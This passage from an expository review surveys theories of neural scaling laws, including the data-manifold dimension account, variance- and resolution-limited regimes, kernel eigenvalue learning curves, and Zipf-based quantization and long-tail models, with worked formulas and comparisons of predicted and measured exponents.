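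In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) show how much tuning can matter. They trained a single layer to reproduce the choices of another, fixed layer, with new examples at every step. Within a single run, the loss under SGD fell as a power law in the number of steps, with an exponent of about 0.34. Under Adam the loss curve bent, so no single exponent fitted it.

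They then searched for the best learning rate at each D and batch size. The data exponent became 0.341 for both optimisers, and results for five others, including Muon, were consistent with that value. SGD's best learning rate hardly depended on D, while Adam's fell roughly as D^(−0.25). Using one learning rate for all data sizes would therefore handicap Adam at some of them, which could look like a difference in exponent. This is a toy model, but the warning applies to any comparison of optimisers. Their explanation for why the exponent is about one third is part of a wider debate about whether the data or the learning process sets the exponents.

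### Changing the data instead

Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the data exponent, but they suspected that filtering or augmenting the data might. To beat a power law, a model has to learn more from each new example than the curve predicts, which they thought would be difficult without changing the data set.

Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories and trained a Wide ResNet on each version. The error depended on the number of categories, but the data exponent did not visibly change. In a separate experiment, they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, which strongly affected the exponent. They suggest that the network mostly learns the structure of the images, regardless of how they are labelled.

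Noise doesn't always have this effect. Bansal and colleagues found that adding artificial noise to their translation data, or filtering the data, changed the data exponent little. Back-translation, in which a model produces one side of each sentence pair by translating real text from the other language, made the exponent significantly worse. A forecast based on human translations could therefore overestimate the benefit of adding back-translated text.

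Selecting training examples carefully might make the curve steeper. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues, which found that with the right rule for discarding examples, error can fall exponentially with the amount of data rather than as a power law. As a random sample grows, more of its examples add little to what the model has already learned, and a good rule removes them. But someone still has to collect and rank the discarded examples, so if D counts only those that remain, the curve understates the data and work required.

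For web text, the measured gains from selection have been smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite DataComp-LM, a 2024 comparison of training sets at budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 operations. Most of the older web data sets it compared were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, while DataComp-LM's own filtered data set reportedly gave a tenfold gain. Even a tenfold gain could occur without a change in the exponent, because lowering the whole curve can reduce the compute needed by that factor at every scale.

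## Can the geometry of the data explain the power law?

Most changes of architecture and optimiser barely alter the data exponent, but adding noise to the input images altered it strongly, which suggests that the exponent reflects some property of the data. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that this property is the data's dimension, the number of independent directions in which the examples vary. In this account, a network divides the space of examples into small cells and makes a simple approximation in each one. A larger network can use smaller cells, but the number needed to cover the space grows very quickly with the dimension.

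### Counting cells

Suppose the right answer is a smooth function of d numbers between 0 and 1, and training data is unlimited. The possible inputs fill a d-dimensional cube. Cut this cube into cells with sides of length s. Since 1/s cells fit along each direction, there are s^(−d) in total. If the model spends a fixed number of parameters on each cell, then, ignoring constant factors,

N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d)

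The simplest model gives one constant answer in each cell. The true function changes across a cell by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s², or N^(−2/d). A model that fits a tilted plane in each cell matches the function's slope as well as its value. What remains comes from curvature and is proportional to s², so the squared error is

loss ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

Tilted planes are a reasonable model for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, because such a network computes a function made of flat pieces. The function can have far more pieces than the network has parameters, but the network can't adjust them independently, so Sharma and Kaplan take N as the effective number of cells. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent because, as in the coin example, its excess is proportional to the squared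 error when errors are small.

| Dimension d | Parameter exponent 4/d | Parameters needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 times |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 20 | 0.2 | 32 times |
| 53 | 0.075 | about 9,700 times |

The same reasoning may explain why power laws hold over such long ranges. In 20 dimensions, halving the side of every cell takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many parameters. A modest change in resolution therefore spans many orders of magnitude in N.

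### Measuring the dimension

A CIFAR10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of the three colours in each pixel. If d were 3,072, the exponent would be about 0.001, and enlarging a network would barely reduce its error. But most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within that part. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it sits in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a surface, in any number of dimensions, a manifold.

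Sharma and Kaplan are concerned with the manifold that a trained network maps its data onto. This manifold depends on the task as well as the data, since a classifier can ignore details that don't affect the class. To measure its dimension, they ran examples through a trained network and recorded the activations, or outputs, of the last hidden layer, which made each example a point. For each point, they divided the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest.

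In a high-dimensional space, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a point's two nearest neighbours tend to be at nearly the same distance from it. If the points are evenly spread over short distances, the share of points for which the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds μ is μ^(−d). The ratio should exceed 1.1 for 83% of points in two dimensions but only 15% in twenty. The estimated dimension is the value of d that best fits the observed ratios. On artificial data, this method was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually gave underestimates above that.

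### Teachers, photographs and text

In the cleanest test, Sharma and Kaplan controlled the dimension directly. They used teacher and student networks, as Rosenfeld's thesis later did, but their teachers had random weights and 2 to 19 inputs, and the students learned from unlimited random examples. Dividing 4 by the parameter exponent gave almost exactly the dimension measured in the students' activations.

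The match with the number of inputs was looser, with a fitted factor of about 5.5 instead of 4. One reason is that random teachers often respond to their inputs in simple ways. When Sharma and Kaplan picked the most non-linear of 5,000 random teachers, the factor fell to 4.6.

They also changed the loss from the squared error to the error raised to a power p. The cell argument then gives an exponent of 2p/d, and the students' exponents agreed with this too. This is a demanding test because the dimension stayed at about 7 while the exponent changed.

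The results on real data were more mixed. The exponent for small convolutional networks on CIFAR10 fitted 4/d well, but it is hard to interpret because the networks overfitted at every size. The power laws for three other image datasets were less regular.

For language, Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in the final layer of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, using the last token of each of 10,000 texts. The first attention layer gave 50 to 80, which would have matched, but they did not use that figure because only the final layer captures what the model uses to predict a single next token. When they used only points from one passage of 1,024 tokens, the dimension was only about 7, so a single dimension may not describe text well.

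### Why the relation is a bound

Cell counting assumes that the function is smooth but has no other helpful structure. If the function is instead a sum of two parts, one depending on three inputs and the other on six others, a network can learn each part separately, so its exponent should depend on the six-dimensional part rather than on all nine dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan built teacher networks of this kind and found that the measured dimension was roughly the sum of the parts' dimensions, while 4 divided by the exponent was close to the dimension of the larger part.

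They therefore treat the relation as a bound:

parameter exponent ≥ 4/d

With d = 90, the lower bound on the exponent is 0.044, and the measured exponent of 0.076 satisfies it. This only weakly supports the theory, because an exponent above the bound can always be attributed to hidden structure, and only one below it would count against the theory. The measured dimension is also more likely to be too low than too high, and a higher dimension would make the bound even lower. A convincing test needs data whose dimension is known and low enough to make the bound hard to satisfy.

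### Four regimes

Bahri and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, extended the argument from parameters to training data. They distinguished four regimes, according to whether the data or the parameters are growing and whether the other is scarce or plentiful.

| What grows | The other resource | What happens to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Network is small | Approaches a plateau, with the gap falling as 1/D |
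| Network width | Data is scarce | Approaches a plateau, with the gap falling as 1/width |
| Training data | Network is very large | Falls as a power of D that depends on the data |
| Network size | Data is very plentiful | Falls as a power of N that depends on the data |

They call the regimes with a plateau "variance-limited", because random fluctuations cause the remaining gap. A training set is a random sample, so the average loss over it differs from the average over all possible data by roughly 1/√D. The trained parameters therefore differ by a similar amount from those that unlimited data would give. These deviations average to zero, so any effect on the loss proportional to them cancels, leaving an effect proportional to their square, which scales as 1/D. The squared error of the coin-flip estimate falls as 1/D for the same reason.

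Similarly, a network's random starting weights make its predictions vary around those of an infinitely wide network, with a variance proportional to 1/width. In a deep network, the parameter count N grows roughly as the square of the width, so an exponent of 1 in width corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5 in N.

Bahri and colleagues confirmed both exponents by training networks of about 1,000 parameters on plenty of data and networks up to 11,585 units wide on only 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 for several architectures, data sets and loss functions.

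This result conflicts with the additive form of Rosenfeld and colleagues. In their formula, the gap between a fixed network's error and its plateau always shrinks with the same data exponent. According to Bahri and colleagues, the gap should eventually shrink as 1/D, whatever the exponent was while data was the bottleneck. The formula that Bansal and colleagues fitted to translation, α × (1/D + C)^p, allows for this change because it is approximately a constant plus a multiple of 1/D when 1/D is much smaller than C.

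The other two regimes are "resolution-limited". Suppose a very large network fits every training example exactly. Its error on a new example depends on the distance to the nearest training example, because neither the network's output nor the true function can change much over a short distance. With D points spread over a d-dimensional manifold, the distance to the nearest one shrinks as D^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving that distance takes about 1,000 times as much data.

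Bahri and colleagues proved that, under weak assumptions about smoothness, the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d). If the network also matches the function's slope near each training point, the error grows as the square of the distance from that point, and the squared error grows as the fourth power of the distance. The loss should then fall as D^(−4/d), the same exponent that cell counting gives for N.

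When student networks learned from random teacher networks with two to nine inputs, the exponent for training set size was close to 4/d. Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship as "less clear" on standard image datasets. Their experiments with merging classes fit the theory better. Merging classes leaves the images unchanged, so the theory predicts that the exponent will stay the same.

### Testing the bound

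Particle physics provides data with a known dimension. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the squared amplitude of a particle collision, which determines how likely each outcome is. If n particles come out, d = 3n − 4 numbers describe the collision. The calculated amplitudes also contain almost no noise, so the irreducible error is close to zero.

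With three outgoing particles, d is 5 and the bound is 0.8. The measured data exponents were between 1.7 and 1.9, depending on network size. With four particles, the bound is 0.5, and the exponent for one such collision was 0.94. Across the collisions that Bahl and colleagues studied, exponents fell as the number of particles increased, which the theory predicts, and nearly all satisfied the bound.

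The exceptions were collisions with two outgoing particles, where d is 2 and the exponent should be at least 2. Bahl and colleagues suggest that sharp peaks in the amplitude slowed learning, which would conflict with the derivation's assumption that the function is nearly linear within each cell. The bound can therefore be tested, and it seems to fail where this assumption fails. It is also too loose for planning, because in the four-particle example a forecast using the bound of 0.5 instead of the measured exponent of 0.94 would have overestimated the data needed for a target precision about thirtyfold.

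A later study of language models used different constants. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved bounds for transformers learning functions that have no jumps but may have kinks. A tilted plane has no advantage at a kink, so the parameter exponent is 2/d. The data exponent is 2/(d + 2), which a rough calculation explains. A network with N parameters has an approximation error of about N^(−2/d), and estimating those parameters from D examples adds about N/D, as in Amari and Murata's formula. The two are equal when

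N = D^(d/(d + 2))

and both then fall as D^(−2/(d + 2)).

Havrilla and Liao trained models with 125 million parameters on web pages, database code and simple synthetic stories. The data exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them. The stories had the lowest dimension and the highest exponent. The agreement is encouraging, but an error of 0.02 is large when all the exponents lie within 0.05 of one another. They also fitted straight lines with no constant for irreducible loss, which tends to make exponents too small. The parameter exponents matched less well. For GPT-2, a dimension of 15.6 implies an exponent of 0.13, but the measured value was 0.076.

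The formulas also imply that the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' fits, the data exponent was larger on eight of nine data sets. This counts against using the bound as an estimate, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which only limits how slowly the error can fall.

The most serious difficulty is that measurements of the dimension d disagree. Havrilla and Liao measured about 13 to 20 for text, while Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. If d were 16, the language model exponent of 0.076 would be far below Sharma and Kaplan's lower bound of 0.25. Part of the gap may come from sampling, because Havrilla and Liao took 32 tokens from each document, and points from a single passage have a much lower dimension. Havrilla and Liao also used a different estimator, which gave lower values when Sharma and Kaplan applied it to the later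 layers of GPT-2.

Calculating the data's dimension from the measured exponent doesn't settle the question. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the 2/d rule to calculate a dimension of 26.3 from Kaplan and colleagues' exponent but about 5.7 from the Chinchilla results. It attributes the difference to Kaplan and colleagues training their large models on too little data. Another likely cause is that Kaplan and colleagues' formula had no constant for irreducible loss.

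An estimator of intrinsic dimension can also return a number when that dimension is undefined. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines one such case, modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), where the estimate still looks plausible under perturbation. Text may not form a smooth manifold either, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Some theorists start from discrete skills instead of a manifold.

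### The kernel version

Theorists can calculate whole learning curves for kernel regression, a simpler method than a neural network. It uses a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. To predict the answer for a new input, kernel regression adds up the input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a weight. An exact formula gives the weights that fit the training answers.

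A 2018 result links kernels to neural networks. An infinitely wide network trained from suitable starting weights with small gradient-descent steps makes the same predictions as kernel regression with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

Every kernel is made up of patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength in the kernel. Broad, smooth patterns usually have larger eigenvalues than finely detailed ones. The function to be learned is a mixture of the same patterns.

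*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derives an approximate learning curve for any kernel. It shows that each new example reduces the error by a larger percentage on patterns with larger eigenvalues. The error on any one pattern eventually falls as 1/D², but there are always patterns with smaller eigenvalues left to learn, so the total error can fall much more slowly. The formula closely matched the errors of a wide network on images of handwritten digits.

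Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, used a simpler rule, that a kernel trained on D examples learns roughly the D strongest patterns and misses the rest. The error is the part of the true function that lies in the missed patterns. By breaking down labelled images in this way, they predicted data exponents of 0.36 for handwritten digits and 0.07 for CIFAR10. The exponents measured from the learning curves were about 0.4 and 0.1. Two different kernels had nearly the same exponents, which suggests that the data mattered more than the choice of kernel.

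Spigler and colleagues also related the exponent to smoothness. If the true function has s continuous derivatives and the kernel is suitable, the exponent is about 2s/d, where d is the dimension of the data. This is 4/d when s is 2. The digit images have 784 pixels, and if d were 784, an exponent of 0.4 would require about 157 derivatives. Distances between neighbouring images gave a dimension of about 15, for which the same exponent requires only three derivatives.

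Bahri and colleagues connected the eigenvalues directly to scaling laws. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−(1+a)) and the true function draws equally on all the kernel's features. Adding up what remains after the D strongest patterns gives

loss ∝ (D+1)^(−(1+a)) + (D+2)^(−(1+a)) + … ≈ D^(−a)/a

A power law in the eigenvalues thus becomes a power law in the loss. The loss scales with N by the same exponent when a model has only N features and unlimited data.

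If a kernel on a d-dimensional manifold has t continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)). When they fall at exactly that rate, a is t/d, so the exponent is again inversely proportional to the dimension.

### Fixed and learned features

The main objection to the kernel account is that a kernel's features do not depend on the answers it has to learn. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) points out that choosing a network's architecture fixes the features of its neural tangent kernel before the network receives any data. A real network changes its features during training and can develop ones that suit the task.

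This affects the exponent as well as the height of the curve. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found realistic cases where networks had significantly larger data exponents than their own tangent kernels taken at the start of training. The networks' exponents were still larger when the kernel came from a network already trained on a fixed number of examples. The kernel also kept changing through most of training, so it did not settle early into a form that theorists could analyse.

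*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) reproduces the effect in a model simple enough to solve. One setting controls how fast the features change, and when it is zero the model is a fixed kernel. Letting training strengthen some existing features and weaken others is enough to improve the exponent.

The fixed-kernel calculation assumes that the true function draws equally on all features. When Bahri and colleagues tested this assumption with real CIFAR-10 labels, it held for only two of the four sets of features they examined, one of them taken from a trained network.

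Eigenvalues calculated before training can therefore give the wrong exponent, while those calculated afterwards include the effect of training. Intrinsic dimension also has to be measured in a trained network, but a small network may be enough. In Sharma and Kaplan's experiments, the dimension rose by only about 10% from the smallest student to the largest. For text, however, Havrilla and Liao found that it rose from 15.6 to 20.0 between models of 410 million and 12.8 billion parameters, which would lower their predicted data exponent from 0.114 to 0.091.

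## Can a long tail of things to learn explain it?

A second family of theories assumes that a network learns a long list of separate facts or skills, and doesn't rely on geometry. A few of these items come up often, but most are rare. The network has either learned a given item or it hasn't. Error falls slowly because the items it still has to learn become increasingly rare.

### Zipf's law

The theories need a rule for how fast the items become rare, and they borrow it from word counts. In most texts, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The most common English word, "the", appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. This is Zipf's law, and its general form is

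frequency of item i ∝ i^(−(1+a))

where i is the rank and a is a constant. A small a means that rare items make up a large share of the total. Word counts have an a close to 0. The law can't hold for an endless list when a is exactly 0, because the frequencies would add up to more than 100%.

### A learner that only memorises

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner whose error could fall with any exponent. Each training example shows one item and its correct label. The learner stores every example, answers correctly if it has met the item before, and otherwise makes an error. If item i has frequency p_i, the chance that D examples all miss it is (1 − p_i)^D, so the expected error is

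error = sum over all i of p_i × (1 − p_i)^D

Items with a frequency well above 1/D have almost certainly appeared in the training set, and items well below it almost certainly haven't. The boundary is where i^(−(1+a)) is about 1/D, so the learner knows roughly the first

D^(1/(1+a))

items. The combined frequency of everything after rank n is proportional to n^(−a). Putting the boundary in place of n gives

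error ∝ D^(−a/(1+a))

In one example with a = 1, the item of rank i has frequency 1/(i(i+1)), so the frequencies are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. They add up to 1, and the items after rank n have a combined frequency of 1/(n+1). Hutter's fuller calculation gives an error of about 0.886/√D.

| Examples D | Items known, roughly | Combined frequency of the rest | Error from the fuller formula |
|---|---|---|---|
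| 100 | 10 | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.99% | 0.89% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.089% |

When a = 1, the data exponent is 0.5. When a = 0.1, it is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, which is close to what Kaplan and colleagues measured for language. Ten times as much data reveals about eight times as many items when a = 0.1, compared with three times as many when a = 1. But the error falls by only 19%, compared with 68%, because so much of the total frequency belongs to items that are still unseen.

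How fast the error falls depends on the tail. If the list has m equally common items, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. So in this model, the exponent is small only when the tail is heavy. Noisy labels don't change the exponent of the Zipf term, but they add a constant to the loss and, when the loss is squared error, a term that falls as 1/D.

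Hutter also applied the formula to the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. A power law fitted the resulting learning curve reasonably well at moderate D. At larger D the error fell faster, because a book has a finite vocabulary.

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", mainly because the learner can't generalise. Seeing a thousand sums would not help it solve a new one. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart raise the same objection in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025). They argue that memorisation can't explain why performance on unfamiliar inputs improves.

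### From facts to skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) partly answer this objection in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by treating the items as skills, such as adding numbers or continuing a numbered list, which they call quanta. They assume that a network learns each quantum completely or not at all, that well-trained networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a Zipf law.

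If a network has learned the first n quanta, its reducible loss comes from the rest and is proportional to n^(−a). The exponents then depend on what limits n:

- If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the parameter exponent is a.
- If a network needs some fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum, n grows as D^(1/(1+a)), as in Hutter's model, and the data exponent is a/(1+a).

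So one measured exponent predicts the other. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.076 for parameters, which implies

0.076 / 1.076 ≈ 0.071

for data, but they measured 0.095. A tenfold increase in data should have lowered the loss by 15%, and it lowered it by 20%. The order is also wrong, because a/(1+a) is always smaller than a. This isn't a clean refutation, since Kaplan and colleagues fitted both exponents without a constant for irreducible loss, and the theory describes only the loss above that level.

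Michaud and colleagues compared the prediction with exponents from several other studies and judged them "too messy" to settle the question. They were encouraged that most of Rosenfeld and colleagues' data exponents seemed to be smaller than the matching parameter exponents. But in Rosenfeld and colleagues' 2019 paper, the data exponent is larger on eight of nine data sets. The discrepancy may come from a mix-up of symbols, because Rosenfeld and colleagues use α for data and β for parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues do the reverse.

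Even a perfect match with measured exponents would not single out the long-tail theory. Havrilla and Liao's geometric bounds give a parameter exponent of 2/d and a data exponent of 2/(d + 2). If a = 2/d, the data exponent equals a/(1 + a), which is the same relation the long-tail theory predicts. Only the version of the geometric account that gives 4/d for both exponents predicts a different relation.

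### A task made of 500 skills

Michaud and colleagues built a task with known skills to show that the mechanism can work in a real network. Each input contains 100 random bits and a label identifying one of 500 puzzles. Each puzzle has its own three bits, and the network must compute whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. The frequencies of the puzzles follow a Zipf law with a = 0.4.

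The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. On any single version, the loss stayed flat and then dropped sharply once the network or the training set was big enough. The loss generally dropped first on the common versions, so hundreds of sudden drops can average out to a smooth curve.

The exponents matched less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Rare versions took less extra training than expected. When the team varied a, the data exponent was well above the prediction for small values of a, which are the ones that matter for language. The number of versions learned did grow roughly as D^(1/(1+a)), and the team suspect they stopped training before the networks had learned some of the versions.

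Other researchers have since solved similar cases exactly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) treats the same puzzle, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) lists proofs for two other simple models. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026), the learner predicts each token from only the previous one and has limited room to represent the vocabulary. Zipf's law for tokens then gives a formula for how error falls as the model gets wider, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. This is a useful test of the theory with natural word frequencies, but pairs of neighbouring tokens involve little of what a large language model learns.

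### Looking for skills in language models

Nobody has a list of the skills needed to predict real language. Michaud and colleagues tried to find them in the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, because the model probably uses the same parameters to predict them.

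Many groups made sense. One, for example, contained different numbers that each continued a sequence. If each group corresponds to a skill, its size should show how often the model uses that skill. The team had measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 from the six smallest Pythia models, leaving out the largest one they tested because it didn't fit the curve. With that exponent, group size should be proportional to rank raised to the power −1.083, but the measured power was about −1.24.

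The team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and called the two values compatible. They are, but so are many others, because a slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 allows a to be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. At the upper end, halving the reducible loss takes about 5 times as many parameters, and at the lower end more than 30 million times as many. When the team tried the method on the 500-version puzzle, where the true slope was −1.4, it returned about −1.1. The sample is also poorly suited to finding a tail, because it contains only tokens that a very small model already predicts well.

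The loss on individual tokens gives mixed support for the idea that skills are all-or-nothing. On some tokens the loss drops suddenly at one model size, but on most it improves at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens of the second kind depend on many quanta at once, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

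### Testing the combined formula

The theory also predicts how parameters and data interact. If both limit the number of skills, a simple way to combine them is

loss = E + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+a)))^a

where A and B are constants. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on five model sizes and four amounts of text, going over each text repeatedly and tuning every run. Here D counts only unique tokens. The formula's typical error was 0.0125, less than half the additive form's 0.0265, although it has four constants and the additive form has five. A version with a fifth constant, which controls how sharply one limit takes over from the other, reduced the error to 0.0080. The ranking was the same on another group's data.

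This is good evidence that the value of extra data depends on model size, which the additive form rules out. It is weaker evidence for skills, because data and model size also interact in Bansal and colleagues' translation formula, which doesn't assume skills. The fitted constants are also hard to take literally. The irreducible loss is 0.31 in the five-constant version, but between 1.7 and 2.1 in the optimiser studies by Wen, Volkova and their colleagues. The largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters and the largest training set 400 million tokens, so the measured losses were still far above the irreducible loss.

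### From word counts to scaling laws

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives scaling from the statistics of text, without assuming a particular kind of network. The argument links Zipf's law to Heaps' law and Hilberg's hypothesis.

Under Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in the first t words of a text grows as t^β, with β between 0 and 1. If the words follow a Zipf law, β is 1/(1+a), and the number of distinct items Hutter's learner has seen grows with the same exponent.

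Hilberg's hypothesis makes a similar claim about information. It says that the total unpredictability of a text of t words, measured as entropy, is about

h × t + c × t^β

where h and c are constants. The first term is unpredictability that no amount of reading removes, so h plays the part of the irreducible loss. The second is what a reader has to learn once and can then reuse. The next word after t words adds h plus an amount proportional to t^(β−1), so the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 1 − β. A model with N parameters can store an amount of information proportional to N, which is enough for the reusable part of about N^(1/β) words. That gives a parameter exponent of (1 − β)/β. With β = 1/(1+a), these are the a/(1+a) and a of the quantization model.

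Dębowski proves that these values are upper limits on the exponents, since a real network may learn less efficiently. The step from Heaps to Hilberg needs the strong assumption that a text is a stream of references to facts and that no fact can be fully worked out from the others.

Unlike the skills in a network, β can be estimated from text alone. Compression programs run on news in several languages give a β of about 0.8, which implies exponents of at most 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' exponents, 0.095 and 0.076, are far below those limits. With a data exponent of 0.2, halving the reducible loss takes 32 times the data, and with 0.095 it takes about 1,500 times. Differences in the amount of text used probably explain little of this gap. Dębowski notes that the estimates come from collections of very different sizes, billions of tokens against trillions, but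 Kaplan and colleagues used at most 23 billion.

Fits that include a floor can instead give exponents that are too high. Barkeshli and colleagues' data exponent for the Chinchilla runs is 0.37, well above the supposed limit of 0.2. This may be because a compression program is itself a learner, so the 0.8 partly reflects how well that program learns. Dębowski notes that measured exponents vary widely, even within single papers, and concludes that derivations of this kind "probably cannot fully explain" this variation.

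### Compared with the geometric account

The long-tail account suits text better than the geometric one because it doesn't require sentences to lie on a smooth surface or have a measurable distance between them. It also explains how a model can suddenly acquire an ability while its average loss falls smoothly, which the geometric account doesn't address. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast when a skill will appear if they could estimate how often it helps to predict the training text.

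The account lacks that estimate. Geometric theories use the data's dimension, which researchers can measure without looking at a scaling curve, even if their answers for text disagree. Researchers have no agreed way to decide what counts as a skill, so they usually work out *a* from the curve it is supposed to explain. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of factual recall, provides a partial substitute. It counted how often 65,026 concepts appear in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. Their frequencies fell with rank as a power law with exponent −1.23, so *a* would be 0.23. But the exponent was about −1 for broad fields and between −3 and −4 for niche topics, so a single Zipf law is only a rough summary.

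The account also assumes that rare skills are no harder to learn than common ones. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) drop this assumption in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. In their version, a network tends to learn a skill early if many examples require it and the network's existing skills make it easy to learn. For instance, learning to compute x⁸ is much easier for a network that can already square numbers. If the number of parameters needed for the skill of rank k grows as k^δ, the parameter exponent becomes a/(1+δ) and the data exponent stays at a/(1+a).

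This can reconcile the theory with Kaplan and colleagues' exponents. An a of 0.105 and a δ of 0.38 reproduce both, and would mean that a skill 1,000 times as far down the list as another needs about 14 times the parameters. But nobody has measured δ for language, and if δ can take any value, one exponent can no longer be used to check the other. Minniti and colleagues tested their theory on logic puzzles in which every skill needed the same number of parameters. The measured exponents were within 6% of the predictions for parameters and within 27% for data. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on natural language.

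Zipf's law may not set the exponent for language models at all. Cagnetta and colleagues generated artificial data from grammars in which each symbol expands into a group of simpler symbols over several levels. They made the frequencies of the expansion rules at one level follow Zipf's law. When a network had to name the symbol at the top, its error eventually fell with Hutter's exponent, a/(1+a). When it had to predict the last token, as a language model does, the exponent depended on the structure of the grammar, and Zipf's law changed only the details of the curve. Power-law learning curves may not require a heavy tail either, since Barkeshli and colleagues found them with random walks, whose data contained no power law.

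## Are the exponents set by the data or by the learning process?

The random-walk experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues are a problem for the geometric and long-tail accounts, because both derive the exponent from a property of the data. In 2026 two research groups gave opposite answers for language models. One calculated the data exponent from the statistics of text and got about 0.15. The other argued that the learning process fixes it at 1/3, so different text raises or lowers the curve without changing the exponent. Neither value matches the exponent of about 0.5 that Barkeshli and colleagues measured.

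Halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times as much data when the exponent is 0.15, 8 times as much when it is 1/3, and 4 times as much when it is 0.5. If the text sets the exponent, choosing better text could make the curve steeper, but if the learning process sets it, a steeper curve requires a different network or a different way of training it.

### Predicting the exponent from text

Francesco Cagnetta, Allan Raventós, Surya Ganguli and Matthieu Wyart argue in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* that the data determine the exponents for text. They start from the idea that a model predicts the next token better when it can use more of the preceding text, and that more training data lets it use tokens from further back.

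Their theory needs two measurements. The first is how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. If H(n) is the lowest average loss that any model could reach with n tokens of context, they assume that

H(n) = E + constant × n^(−γ)

where E is the irreducible loss. The second is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. For each distance n, they tabulated how much more or less often every pair of tokens occurs than chance would produce, and measured the strongest pattern in the table. Its strength falls as n^(−β), where β describes the text and is not the data exponent.

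A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from chance. Frequencies estimated from D tokens have random errors of about 1/√D, as in the coin example, so a correlation at distance n is visible when

n^(−β) > 1/√D, or n < D^(1/(2β))

The longest useful context therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). Putting this in place of n in the formula for H(n) gives

loss − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The team measured γ and β on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103. On TinyStories, doubling the useful context requires about 3.4 times as much data and removes about 20% of the reducible loss. The last column of the table below gives 95% intervals for the exponents of GPT-2-style transformers, fitted to the eight smallest training sets.

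| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

Unlike most long-tail accounts, this theory makes its predictions without using the learning curves.

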